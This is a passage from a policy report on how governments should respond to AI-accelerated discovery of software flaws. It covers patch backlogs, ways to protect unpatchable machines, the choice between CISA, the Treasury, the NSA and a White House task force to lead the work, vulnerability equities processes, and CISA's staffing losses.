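But the NCSC's claim is less reassuring than it sounds, because it describes what would happen if organisations followed the advice, and most have been slow to do so. It also covers only the attacks the agency has seen, which probably include too many of the easily detected kind. And good practice has become harder to achieve. In a December post, Haigh asks organisations to patch internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)", while the hospital takes 25 days. CISA gives federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, and some experts already doubt that agencies can meet that deadline.

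### Data that would settle the matter

The most useful comparison would be between organisations that follow the advice on basic protections and those that do not. Suppose 4,000 organisations have the protections and 6,000 lack them. In a year before the new tools, attackers break into 8 of the first group (0.2%) and 60 of the second (1%). If the figures a year later are 16 and 120, the unprotected organisations are still five times as likely to be broken into, and the advice works as well as before. If they are 60 and 120, the rates are 1.5% and 2%, and the advice has lost most of its value.

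Governments could collect such data. The NCSC knows which organisations hold a Cyber Essentials certificate, and the British bill will bring it more incident reports. Each report could record whether the victim had installed the relevant patch, whether investigators found signs of an AI agent, how long the attacker took to do damage, and how many hours of service the victim lost. Monthly totals would have to use the same definitions. Certified organisations may be more careful in other ways, so changes over time in the gap between them and uncertified organisations would be more informative than the gap in a single year.

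Different results would support different proposals:

| Finding | Proposal it would support |
|---|---|
| Most victims lacked basic protections | Legal duties, or better help with the basics |
| Many victims had good protections, and attackers used zero-days | Early access to models and coordinated repair |
| Attackers did serious damage within minutes of getting in | AI defences that act without waiting for a person |
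| Attempts rose sharply but damage did not | The present role, with enough staff for the extra work |

AISI could also improve its tests by running Zero Energy again with a security team on duty, which would show whether defenders catch the model during those 15 hours. It already plans to test attackers who start outside the network separately from those who start inside. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Such a test would be closer to the attacks the NCSC described in November, in which people sometimes took over from the agents.

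Governments cannot wait for all of this. A year of consistent data would not be ready before the end of 2027, by which time the NCSC expects open models to match the ones that solved Zero Energy. The present evidence justifies measures that would be useful even if the forecasts prove too pessimistic, such as retiring old servers and giving agencies early warning of what new models can do. It gives much weaker support for letting AI agents act on hospital networks without a person's approval, because a mistake there could cause harm, and better data might show that the risk was unnecessary.

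## Is the shortage in finding flaws or in fixing them?

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a patch and the people who run the software install it. If too few flaws are being found, an agency helps most by scanning code with the best models. If flaws are already being found faster than they can be fixed, finding more only adds to the backlog, and the agency would do better to rank which ones to fix first or help owners block attacks in the meantime. Earlier discovery would probably not have saved the Gatehouse hospital, which had not installed a patch that was already available.

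The evidence from 2026 points mainly to a shortage in fixing flaws. This shortage is worst among volunteer software projects and organisations with old equipment, and much milder at companies that can write fixes quickly and send them to users automatically.

### How fast discovery has grown

Mozilla scanned the code of its Firefox browser with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and fixed 22 security flaws in version 148. It then tried an early version of Mythos Preview and fixed 271 flaws in version 150, according to the announcement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026).

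That total is a poor measure of the danger. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* reports that the official advisory credited Claude with only three CVE entries, which suggests that many of the 271 were minor. Mozilla did not disclose how severe the 271 were, although 14 of the 22 earlier flaws were high-severity, according to RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*.

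The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and Android phones, shows a similar rise. Spengler (2026), in *Linux kernel CVEs hit a record pace in May*, counted 177 new CVE entries in March, 378 in April and 892 by late May. Horne's figure of more than a thousand patched kernel flaws was for October. TechSpot (2026) reports that by September each version of the kernel fixed nearly 2,000 flaws, compared with about 500 in earlier years. Most of these flaws are low priority and are often in old or obscure code for particular devices, according to the Phoronix report quoted in Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release*.

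Monthly counts also depend on when maintainers publish their entries. In July the Linux kernel project published 432 CVE entries in about 31 hours, and Schaumann (2026), in *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, asked a security mailing list how anyone could cope. The kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman replied that the entries had been waiting for weeks because he had fallen behind during six weeks of conferences and holidays. He had used part of a weekend to shorten the queue. He still expected the number of flaws found by AI to keep rising and predicted "a very long 18 months" of work (Greg KH (2026), in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*).

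The NCSC had warned of such a surge on 1 May. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that Whitehouse told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI exposes decades of insecure or outdated code. He advised them to update internet-facing systems first, automate updates where possible and expect to patch more often.

A hospital's patching work grows when software makers release updates more often, or when more of the products it uses need updating. The number of fixes in each update matters less. One browser update installs all 271 Firefox fixes, and testing a new kernel takes a similar time whether it contains 40 fixes or 400.

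### Where the figures of 32 and 43 days come from

Aspen Digital and others, citing Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, write that the median time to resolve a flaw in the KEV catalogue has risen from 32 days to 43. The repair figures cover more than 13,000 organisations and a period that ended in October 2025, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. Verizon acknowledges in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) that the data predate the latest frontier models, so Mythos Preview cannot have caused the slowdown.

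The 32-day and 43-day figures may not be comparable. In a passage ASIS International quotes from Verizon's 2025 report, 32 days is the median for "edge" devices, which connect a network to the internet, such as firewalls and remote access servers. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet attacks, gives the 2025 report's median for all KEV flaws as 38 days. If the 43 days also covers all KEV flaws, as it seems to, the true increase is five days, not 11. Verizon may have recalculated the earlier figure for its new report, which would also explain the difference.

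The fall in the share of KEV flaws that organisations fully fixed is stronger evidence that repairs fell behind, because GreyNoise reports the same starting figure of 38% for all KEV flaws. The typical organisation also had 16 of these flaws to fix, up from 11.

Qualys, which supplied Verizon with repair records, found that individual repairs had not slowed. In Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, the median time from detecting a flaw on a machine to fixing it stayed at nine days, and the mean fell from 32 days to about 24. These times exclude flaws that nobody fixed. They can also be much shorter than the time an organisation needs to fix a flaw on all its machines. If a hospital patches 90 computers on day 9 and the last ten on day 43, the median repair time is nine days, even though the hospital needed 43 days to finish.

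The repair workload grew. Qualys counts each KEV flaw on each machine separately, and its total rose by 78% in a year, from 296 million to 527 million. Four weeks after CISA had listed a flaw, 35% of the affected machines still had it, up from 27%. These records are good evidence that repair teams have too much work. Qualys concludes that organisations need automated repair, which it sells, but the records support that conclusion less strongly.

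Attackers benefit when organisations are slow to install patches. Martin reports that the NCSC found even hackers linked to foreign states often used flaws for which the victim had not installed an existing patch in time.

### Illustration 1: a growing backlog

Suppose a large organisation learns of 1,000 flaws in its systems each week and its staff fix 700. The backlog grows by 300 a week, or 15,600 a year. If an agency's scanner finds another 500 flaws a week, the backlog grows by 800 a week. If the agency instead helps staff fix 300 more a week, the backlog stops growing but doesn't shrink.

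The order of repairs matters as well as their number. Suppose attackers will use ten of each week's 1,000 flaws. Staff who choose at random will, on average, fix seven of the ten and leave three, while staff who can recognise all ten will fix them first. The backlog is the same size in both cases but far less dangerous in the second.

The real proportion may be about that low. Qualys counted 48,172 flaws disclosed in 2025 and found that only 357 (0.74%) could be exploited remotely, had working exploit code and were being used by attackers. The difficulty is recognising them early. Organisations fixed only 12% of KEV cases before CISA listed the flaw, down from 17% a year earlier.

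### Illustration 2: exposure after an exploit appears

Suppose an exploit appears one day after a flaw becomes public, and a company installs the patch on day 43. Attackers can use the flaw for 42 days. If the company installs the patch in half the time, on day 21.5, it is still exposed for 20.5 days.

If attackers choose a few victims each day, that improvement halves the exposure and roughly halves the risk. But if an automated campaign reaches every exposed server in the first week, the faster company suffers the same break-in as the slower one. Disconnecting the server on day 2 would cut its exposure to the internet to a single day, even with the patch still weeks away.

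Faster patching helps much more when attackers are slow. If the exploit appears on day 30, patching on day 43 leaves 13 days of exposure, while patching in half that time leaves none. The time to exploit varies so widely between flaws that organisations need both faster patching and a way to protect machines until they are patched.

### How much AI speeds up repairs

AI already helps rank flaws. In a reply under the same title as Kroah-Hartman's, Alsawaf (2026), who works for a Linux distributor, described using Claude models to sort 481 kernel flaws for about $192, or 40 cents each. A cheap model read each flaw's basic description and set aside 214. It then read the code changes for the remaining 267 and dropped 204. A stronger model analysed the last 63 in depth, dropped 36 and tried to refute its own findings on the other 27.

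Alsawaf concluded that none of the 481 flaws needed an emergency patch for Linux users in general, but that a few were urgent for particular set-ups, such as servers that run strangers' programs on certain AMD processors. Repeated checking overturned two earlier ratings and corrected the reasoning behind a third. But the first stage dismissed 214 flaws without a check of the code, so any dangerous flaw among them would not have reached the later checks.

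Schaumann had doubted that such sorting would help much if it flagged a dozen flaws as urgent one day and another 25 the next. Kroah-Hartman suggested a simpler filter that does not need AI. An organisation can compare the files each flaw affects with the files its kernel uses, which normally leaves about 10% of the flaws to consider. He would rather people installed every update than chose among them, and pointed out that Android does this for billions of devices.

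The US government has meanwhile reduced some of its help with ranking flaws. Eclypsium, a device security company, reports that NIST announced in April 2026 it would stop adding details such as severity scores to most entries in its national database of flaws. Submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST still prioritizes KEV flaws and flaws in software that the federal government uses.

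There is also good evidence that AI can write patches. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, in about 45 minutes on average. Mozilla used AI to fix flaws as well as find them, and its 271 fixes show that a well-staffed company can keep up with a large batch of discoveries, though not how much of the work AI did.

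Volunteer projects have fared worse. Aspen Digital reports that Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects found 23,019 possible flaws. Anthropic had confirmed 1,587 of high or critical severity and reported about 530 to maintainers, who had patched 75 by 22 May. That was barely six weeks after the model's announcement, so many reports were probably recent. But several maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they lacked the capacity to design fixes. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites similar backlogs as the reason for the closure of bug-reporting programmes, including the one for cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool.

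Testing is harder to speed up because part of it has to happen where the software runs. An AI system can write hundreds of tests for Gatehouse in the maker's office, but only the hospital can check that nurses can still open patient records through its 15-year-old laboratory system. Qualys' records suggest this limit is firm. In each of four years, organisations fixed only about 40% of KEV cases within a week of detecting them, despite better tools. Qualys attributes this to testing, approvals and the need to keep the business running. Faster patch-writing would therefore help software makers first, and could leave the hospital with more updates to install.

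### When patching is too slow

Some machines will never get a patch. In Qualys' latest data, about 9% of cases, or some 47 million, were still open a year after CISA listed the flaw. That share had fallen by only 0.7 percentage points in the last 12 weeks. Qualys lists likely reasons, such as systems too important to interrupt, old designs and confusion over who owns a machine. Whitehouse, quoted by the security company Check Point, adds that makers no longer issue updates for some old technology.

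Owners of such machines can still make an attack harder or less damaging:

| Measure | How it helps | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Take the machine off the internet | Strangers cannot reach the flaw directly | An intruder already inside the network still can |
| Add a "virtual patch" | A firewall blocks the messages that trigger the flaw | Attackers may find a message that the rule misses |
| Divide the network | A break-in on an office computer does not spread to vital machines | Staff must know which connections those machines need |
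| Replace old equipment | It removes flaws that the maker will never fix | It is expensive and can take months |
| Keep offline backups and practise working by hand | The service recovers sooner after an attack | It does not stop criminals from stealing data |

The first three measures leave the flaw in place. If a technician later opens a connection for a supplier and forgets to close it, the old machine is exposed again. Owners therefore need a list of these temporary protections and a date to review each one.

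### Help for organisations that cannot stop their machines

Suppose a bottling factory stops its production line for maintenance every March and September. In April, the maker of the computer that controls the line releases a patch. The factory will not install the patch until September, five months later, however quickly an AI model wrote it. Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse, could have helped the maker receive a clear report of the flaw, but it cannot bring the factory's maintenance forward.

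An agency could help the factory through the summer by working with the maker on instructions for that model of computer. The factory needs to know which messages to block, which connections the line depends on and what signs of a break-in to look for, so an alert with only the words "patch immediately" is useless here. A technician could then install a firewall, perhaps during a short pause between shifts, so that only the two engineers' workstations can send commands to the computer.

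Shared testing could save small utilities a lot of work. Suppose 200 water companies use the same pump controller and each needs three days to test a patch. That is 600 working days. If an agency and the manufacturer spent 20 days testing the patch in a laboratory, and each company then needed only half a day for a local check, the total would fall to 120 days. The saving would be smaller if the companies had set up their controllers differently from one another. The agency would also have to publish what it tested, so that a company with an unusual set-up would know not to rely on the result.

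Scanning is also useful if it looks for exposed machines as well as new flaws in code. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre reminds organisations that they cannot patch systems they do not know exist. A hospital that learns it has a forgotten Gatehouse server on the internet can disconnect it that afternoon. The British government's monitoring service for public bodies suggests that alerting the right person can speed up repairs.

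A powerful AI model would help small operators more if someone also taught them to use it. Aspen Digital wants CISA to offer a catalogue of AI tools with worked examples, training and help with checking results. It warns that tools without that support would deliver "noise without signal". It suggests working through local groups that already help small organisations, such as university cybersecurity clinics and volunteer corps. For example, a clinic's students could help a water company's only technician confirm which of 30 reported flaws affect the company's pumps.

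The hardest flaws for hospitals to fix are those in medical machines whose manufacturers must approve any change. An agency could ask the manufacturer to set a date for approving a patch, and tell every affected hospital how to isolate the machine until then. If the manufacturer has stopped supporting a scanner, the hospital may have to replace it, and would need money as well as the agency's advice.

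## Which part of government should lead?

Countries disagree about where in government to put the staff who call manufacturers, test patches and rank flaws. Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand put their cyber centres inside signals intelligence agencies. The United States and Germany have civilian agencies, while France's agency, ANSSI, comes under the prime minister. In 2026 the US government moved much of its leadership on AI and cybersecurity from CISA, its civilian cyber agency, to the Treasury and the White House.

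### Skill, secrets, trust and power

| | Civilian agency, such as CISA | Centre inside an intelligence service, such as the NCSC | White House or finance ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Knows the systems that power, water and health companies run | Can call on the service's own hackers and codebreakers | Small expert staff, so it borrows from other agencies |
| Secret intelligence | Sees what the intelligence agencies pass on | Sees it directly | The White House can ask for anything, a finance ministry for less |
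| Companies' trust | Does no spying and regulates little | Keeps secrets well, but may want a flaw for spying | Banks know the Treasury, but it also contains a bank regulator |
| Power to act | CISA can give orders to federal civilian agencies | Britain's NCSC mostly advises | The White House can direct departments |

The powers of CISA, the NSA and the president's staff differ mainly inside government, since none of them can order a private hospital to install a patch. CISA can make a federal department repair a server, but it does not have the power, as the president's staff does, to make the NSA explain what it knows about the attackers.

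Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for technical experts considering government jobs, says the NSA has some of the deepest cyber talent in the government. CISA coordinates security advice across all 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The Treasury has long protected the financial sector but had very little to do with AI policy before 2026, so few people would have picked it to lead on skill and experience alone.

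### How the Treasury came to lead the clearinghouse

The Treasury's role grew out of warnings from financial institutions. Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that early in 2026 they told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that advanced models could leave payment systems open to attack. One of those systems is Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs and banks use to send each other money instantly. It carried more than 54 million transfers, worth over $283 trillion, in the first quarter of 2026. Private alternatives could not handle all of that traffic if Fedwire went down.

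Bessent met with the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He then pressed for faster action across critical infrastructure, well beyond finance, which put him in conflict with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director at the White House. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on conversations with officials, that the two disagreed over who was responsible for what and that Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly.

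The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June largely settled the matter in Bessent's favour. It put the Treasury in charge of forming the clearinghouse and required it only to consult CISA, the NSA and the national cyber director. Axios, reporting on a May draft, described this as a shift from CISA's central role in identifying flaws and warning about them. CISA kept its power to issue binding directives, and the order required it to use that power within 30 days.

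Kelley (2026), in *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*, reported on 11 June that officials had also discussed giving CISA a larger technical job, scanning federal networks with Mythos. The job would have suited CISA, which already protects those networks.

Putting the Treasury in charge makes most sense for banks, because they already deal with Treasury officials and a failure at one bank can spread to others within hours. It makes less sense for a water company, which has no reason to have contacts there. ClearanceJobs' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cyber Initiative to Counter Emerging Threats* (2026) raised the question of whether the Pentagon or CISA should have led instead.

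Even the banks may not trust the Treasury. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is part of the Treasury, so the lawyer's warning about regulators, which Pape reported, applies to the Treasury too. The Treasury would need to keep its examiners from seeing those reports and convince the banks that it had done so.

### The White House task force

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

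Trump wanted the task force to work with critical infrastructure operators, among others. Working with those operators is CISA's main job, yet CISA was "nowhere to be seen" at the launch (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Four weeks later, the agency was still missing from public discussion of the group. Experts told Geller (2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*) that without CISA, the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators. CISA staff may be helping out of public view, but a power company can decide whom to call based only on the involvement it has seen.

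At its meeting on 15 October, the task force agreed to ask the president's council of science advisers for a report on AI risks, with cybersecurity and critical infrastructure as one of three subjects. It also adopted its charter, which began a 120-day period for its work (Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Counted from 15 October, that period ends on 12 February 2027.

According to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026), the task force's members discussed in November how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks. CISA had still not finished its rule on reporting serious incidents. If the task force designs a separate scheme, a company under attack could have to work out which one applies.

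Later that month Cairncross left, and Clayton, who already ran the intelligence community and the AI task force, also became acting national cyber director, heading the office that coordinates cyber policy. A senior official cited in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) said that Clayton's existing work overlapped with cybersecurity and that he meant to stay only until the Senate confirmed a successor. Trump planned to nominate Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer and a former security chief at Unilever. A White House spokesperson described the administration's approach as "whole-of-government".

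This arrangement has some advantages. A threat that affects banks, spies, hospitals and AI companies extends beyond any one department's remit, so somebody has to settle disputes between departments. Clayton can also see secret intelligence that a civilian agency would have to request. But a task force with a 120-day deadline cannot build the contacts that an agency develops over years. A former senior official complained to Sabin that constant turnover had left the country with "no cyber leadership team in place". Another former official thought the changes could concentrate more authority in the White House.

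### What former officials and companies said about CISA

Much of the criticism came in May, before the task force existed. Suzanne Spaulding, who led the office that became CISA, told Axios that the agency should not "wait to be given marching orders" and needed to help develop the plan. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cyber coordinator, said CISA would normally explain to policymakers how threats were changing and how industry was responding. He thought it now lacked "the bench strength" to do so.

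James Lewis, a former US cyber diplomat, thought a secondary role for CISA, focused on cybersecurity, was "probably the best that we can expect now". One industry source described the agency as "at the table, not in the game". Another said the cuts and uncertainty had made it harder for companies to know whom to share intelligence with, and that CISA's remaining staff seemed less free to work with industry than before.

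The last complaint matters most for deciding who should lead, because it concerns work that CISA once did well enough that companies miss it. But the sources were anonymous, and people who had worked closely with CISA were likely to value those contacts.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes CISA as "in tatters" after nearly all its senior career officials left. The agency's decline is partly political. A source familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that the president associates CISA with Chris Krebs, its former director, who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. That explains why CISA lost influence, but it doesn't show which agency would get flaws fixed faster.

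CISA also faced doubts before the cuts. In 2020 Russian spies used a corrupted update from the software company SolarWinds to enter at least nine federal agencies. CISA's intrusion detection system missed them, and a private security company found the campaign. In 2024 attackers got into two of CISA's own systems through flaws in Ivanti remote access products that CISA had been warning others about.

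Companies were also leaving CISA's automated exchange of threat data, one of its main sharing schemes. The number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, according to a 2024 report by the Homeland Security Department's inspector general. This was well before the staff cuts of 2025, so restoring the old CISA would not be enough to restore companies' interest. But the Treasury has security failures too. Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reports that an incident hit systems at the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network in November 2026. A single break-in is weak evidence about which department should lead.

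Some people want CISA to do more. A report in August called for the government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency for protecting models and data centres (Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). AI developers would then have a regular contact at CISA, which could help the agency learn what new models can do.

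### Whether the White House can coordinate

Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in 2021 because earlier coordinators had depended on each president's wishes. The first Trump administration had abolished the previous post in 2018. Supporters want the new office at the centre of policy. CyberScoop's *National cyber director Sean Cairncross faces challenges on policy bureaucracy threats* quotes Brian Harrell, who worked on infrastructure protection in Trump's first term, calling for it to be "the air traffic controller on all things cyber".

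The national cyber director has few independent powers. Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, repeats an early warning from cyber policy experts John Costello and Mark Montgomery that the director's influence depends on closeness to the president. The events of May 2026 support their warning. Trump postponed the executive order hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks objected. Neither Cairncross nor Bessent knew in advance.

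Frazier wants Congress to give the cyber director "primary responsibility" for national cyber strategy and more say over other agencies' cyber spending. Congress did something similar for trade. The State Department once led trade negotiations, and Congress worried that foreign policy was steering them, so it created a special representative in 1962 and later strengthened the post by law. The cyber director's office, with about 85 staff, could settle a dispute between the Treasury and CISA but could not handle thousands of flaw reports, so it would still need an agency to do the daily work.

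### The conflict inside an intelligence agency

Giving that work to an intelligence agency raises a different problem. Suppose NSA analysts find the missing length check in Gatehouse, and learn that a hostile army uses the same program at its supply depots. The agency's defensive staff want to tell the maker at once so that hospitals can patch. Its intelligence staff want to keep the flaw secret and use it to read the army's orders. The agency cannot do both, because a patch for the hospitals would also reach the army.

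The NSA has sometimes put spying first and sometimes defence. It reportedly used the flaw behind the WannaCry outbreak for more than five years, and told Microsoft only after someone had stolen the exploit. In January 2020, it reported a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates, although it could have used the flaw for spying. It also put defence first in December 2026, when it publicly warned about weak cryptography that a codebreaking agency might have preferred other countries to keep using.

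Moving the defenders to a civilian agency does not remove the conflict between fixing flaws and exploiting them. The NSA would still find flaws and want to keep some secret, and CISA might never hear about those. When both teams work in one organisation, as they do at GCHQ, the defenders have a good chance of knowing what the spies have found. But outsiders can't see which team got its way, so a foreign software maker that receives a call from the NCSC may wonder which flaws GCHQ is keeping secret.

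The same worry applies to model testing. The NSA's director judges how dangerous models are and decides which ones count as covered frontier models. The director also commands US Cyber Command, which carries out military cyber operations and might want to use the same models. Horizon reports that OpenAI and others argued for a civilian agency to do the evaluations, as AISI does in Britain.

### How the equities processes decide

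Governments call the competing interests in a flaw "equities". The US government published the charter of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process in November 2017. It covers flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known, and works in steps:

1. An agency that finds such a flaw sends it to a secretariat at the NSA, with a recommendation to disclose or keep it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other participants within one business day. Ten departments and agencies take part, including the Treasury, Homeland Security, Commerce and the CIA.
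3. Any of them with an interest in the flaw has five business days to agree or object.
4. If they disagree, they have seven more business days to discuss it. A review board, which normally meets once a month, takes the cases they cannot settle.
5. The board tries to reach a consensus and otherwise votes. An agency that loses can appeal to the White House.

The participants consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do, and how useful it would be for intelligence or police work. They also consider the effect on American companies and allies. If they decide to disclose the flaw, the government aims to tell the product's maker within seven business days. If they keep the flaw secret, they must review the decision every year.

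GCHQ published an outline in 2018 of how Britain decides whether to disclose a flaw. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC, considers each flaw first, and a board with members from other departments considers the disputed ones. The NCSC's chief executive chairs the committee that oversees both. Officials start from the assumption that disclosure is in the national interest, and they review each decision to keep a flaw secret at least once a year. GCHQ makes an exception for software that its maker no longer supports, on the grounds that nobody would write a patch. But a hospital warned about a flaw in an unsupported scanner could still disconnect it.

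The British arrangement gives the senior role to a defender, while the American one gives more civilian departments a vote. Neither government publishes how many flaws it keeps secret. The US government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which had gone through the process in an earlier year, but outsiders can't tell whether 39 was most of the total or a small part of it.

### Reviewing flaws by the thousand

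These processes suit an agency whose experts occasionally find a flaw, but companies using AI now find thousands. Most of those flaws would never reach an equities board, because the American charter exempts flaws that researchers find and intend to disclose quickly. A bank's report to Gold Eagle should also be exempt. But Trump's order also directs the clearinghouse to discover flaws, and the government has not explained whether those flaws would go through the equities process.

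Suppose government scanning finds 1,000 new flaws a month. If ten agencies each spend ten minutes on every flaw, they need about 1,670 hours a month, or the full-time work of ten people. If they disagree about 5% of the flaws and the board spends half an hour on each of those, its monthly meeting lasts 25 hours. A disputed flaw also takes 13 business days to reach the board, and attackers may be using a similar model to look for it in the meantime.

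AI also weakens the usual reason for keeping a flaw secret, that nobody else is likely to find it. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that outsiders publicly disclosed about 5.7% of a stock of zero-days within a year. If widely available models raised that to 5.7% a month, outsiders would disclose about half the stock within a year. Criminals do not disclose the flaws they find, so the true rate of rediscovery would be higher in both cases.

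A spy agency could fairly argue that it needs a few valuable secret flaws more than ever, because defenders are using AI to repair the ones it relies on. But that doesn't justify a slow review of every flaw. An agency that can find a new way into a target within days also loses less when it discloses a flaw.

Governments could instead disclose flaws by default and review only the exceptions. They would automatically report any flaw that a commercially available model can find to the software's maker, unless an agency asked within five business days to withhold it and gave reasons. If agencies objected to 20 of the 1,000 flaws, the board could consider those properly. A cap on how many flaws an agency may hold would force it to choose the most valuable ones. The government would still have to space out its reports to small volunteer projects.

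### What would show that one arrangement works better

Comparing agencies on the obvious measure, average time from report to fix, would mislead if they handle different mixes of cases. Suppose makers take 15 days to fix a cloud service and 60 days to fix hospital equipment, whichever agency contacts them. If the Treasury handles 90 cloud cases and 10 equipment cases, its average is 19.5 days. If CISA handles 30 and 70, its average is 46.5 days. The Treasury would look more than twice as fast, even though the choice of agency had no effect on how long each fix took.

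Gold Eagle could avoid this by dividing similar reports at random between two teams, one led by the Treasury and one by CISA. With a few hundred cases per team, a difference of a week or two would probably be detectable. The government should count both the days until the software maker releases a patch and the days until operators install it, because CISA's contacts with utilities would help mainly with installation.

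Companies' willingness to share is harder to measure, since nobody can count the reports they decided not to send. Useful signs would be the proportion of companies that submit a second report and the level of detail companies offer before any law requires it. The fall in participation in CISA's exchange is similar evidence, though companies may have left because the data was poor rather than because they distrusted the agency.

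If a cyber agency is part of an intelligence service, the most useful figures for judging it would be how many flaws it keeps secret, how long it keeps them, and how often someone else finds or exploits one during that time. Governments could publish these as yearly totals without naming any products. The agency's judgement would look sound if outsiders found 2% of its secret flaws in a year, but if they found 40%, hospitals would have been running a large risk for flaws that did not stay secret.

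## Can agencies hire and keep the people they need?

Whichever part of government leads, it needs people who can check a flaw, call the right manufacturer and help a hospital under attack. CISA lost about a third of its staff between early 2025 and the spring of 2026, and is now trying to rebuild. Some officials hope AI can make up for part of the loss, and in August 2025 the federal government's chief information officer expressed that hope about staff cuts across the government.

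### How many people CISA has lost

The most reliable figures are the federal personnel data in the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026).

| Date | CISA staff |
|---|---|
| End of September 2024 | 3,395 |
| End of September 2025 | 3,178 |
| End of March 2026 | 2,285 |

CISA's official headcount fell by 1,110, or 33%, in 18 months. Most of the fall appears in the last six months, although Geller (2025), in *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far*, reported that roughly 1,000 people had left by June 2025. This is probably because many employees who accepted the government's offer to resign stopped work in the spring but stayed on the payroll until the end of September. Official headcounts can therefore take months to show a loss of working staff.

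Then the Department of Homeland Security went without funding for 76 days, until the end of April 2026. During the shutdown, Andersen told Congress that CISA had sent home about 60% of its workforce and that the rest were working without pay. The agency had 1,000 vacancies, and six members of a highly technical team that hunts for intruders had resigned in one day, according to The Record's *CISA's acting chief warns shutdown is increasing cyber risks, causing resignations*. He feared that technical people would stop seeing CISA as a "choice employer". In September 2025, he had rejected criticism that the cuts had "degraded" the agency's work, CyberScoop reported.

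### Why the budget cut and the hiring plan are compatible

In April 2026 the president proposed a budget for the 2027 fiscal year that news reports described as cutting up to $707 million and 766 jobs from CISA. AFCEA's *U.S. Administration Proposes $707 Million Cut in CISA Programs* explains that $707 million is the total cut to programmes. After additions and transfers, CISA's budget would fall by about $385 million to $2.49 billion. The 766 jobs are full-time equivalents, a measure of hours worked, and the number of posts would fall by 867.

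Many of those posts were already empty. The proposal would fund 2,865 posts, 580 more than CISA had filled in March. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress on 3 June that he wanted to increase staff from roughly 2,200 to about 2,800 (CyberScoop, *DHS Secretary Markwayne Mullin pinpoints optimal CISA staffing levels*, 2026). He could hire those 600 people within the reduced budget. Together, the two plans would restore about half of the lost staff and make the rest of the loss permanent.

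Mullin thought 2,800 staff would be enough if states did more of the work with money saved at CISA, but the administration had not proposed giving them that money. Later in June he described the agency as "about half-staffed" (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). Its 2,200 staff were 79% of his 2,800 target, so either he was exaggerating or he thinks CISA needs far more people than that target.

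Congress may not accept the cut. For 2026 it gave CISA $2.61 billion, about $227 million more than the administration had requested.

The types of post matter more than the total. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the proposal would cut 301 vacant posts and the 223 posts in a chemical-plant inspection programme whose legal authority had lapsed. Losing those would do little harm to CISA's work on software flaws. But the proposal would also cut 71 of the field advisers who help utilities and local governments, $18 million in extra pay for cyber specialists, and perhaps 240 penetration tests a year, in which CISA staff try to break into an organisation's systems with its permission. It would add 137 "critical" posts and 53 state coordinators, 50 of them junior.

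### How the hiring is going

On 23 March Andersen told staff that the department had approved 329 "mission critical hires" and that CISA would loosen its rules on flexible working (Doubleday, in *CISA eyes plan for more than 300 new hires*). In June he expected to have made 180 tentative offers by the end of the month, MeriTalk reported. On 9 September most of the new staff had still not started work, and about 250 were waiting for security clearances or start dates.

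Even if all 250 join and nobody leaves, CISA will have about 2,535 people, 265 short of Mullin's target. If one in ten people left each year, CISA would need to hire about 765 people to grow from 2,285 to 2,800 in a year, about 515 for growth and 250 to replace those who left. That is more than twice the number it planned to hire in March.

The rebuilding also depends on the Senate confirming a director. Mullin expected it to take about 12 months, possibly longer, after the confirmation, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026). CISA has had no confirmed director since January 2025. An earlier nominee, Sean Plankey, withdrew in April 2026 after months of delay, and Andersen has led the agency in an acting role since February.

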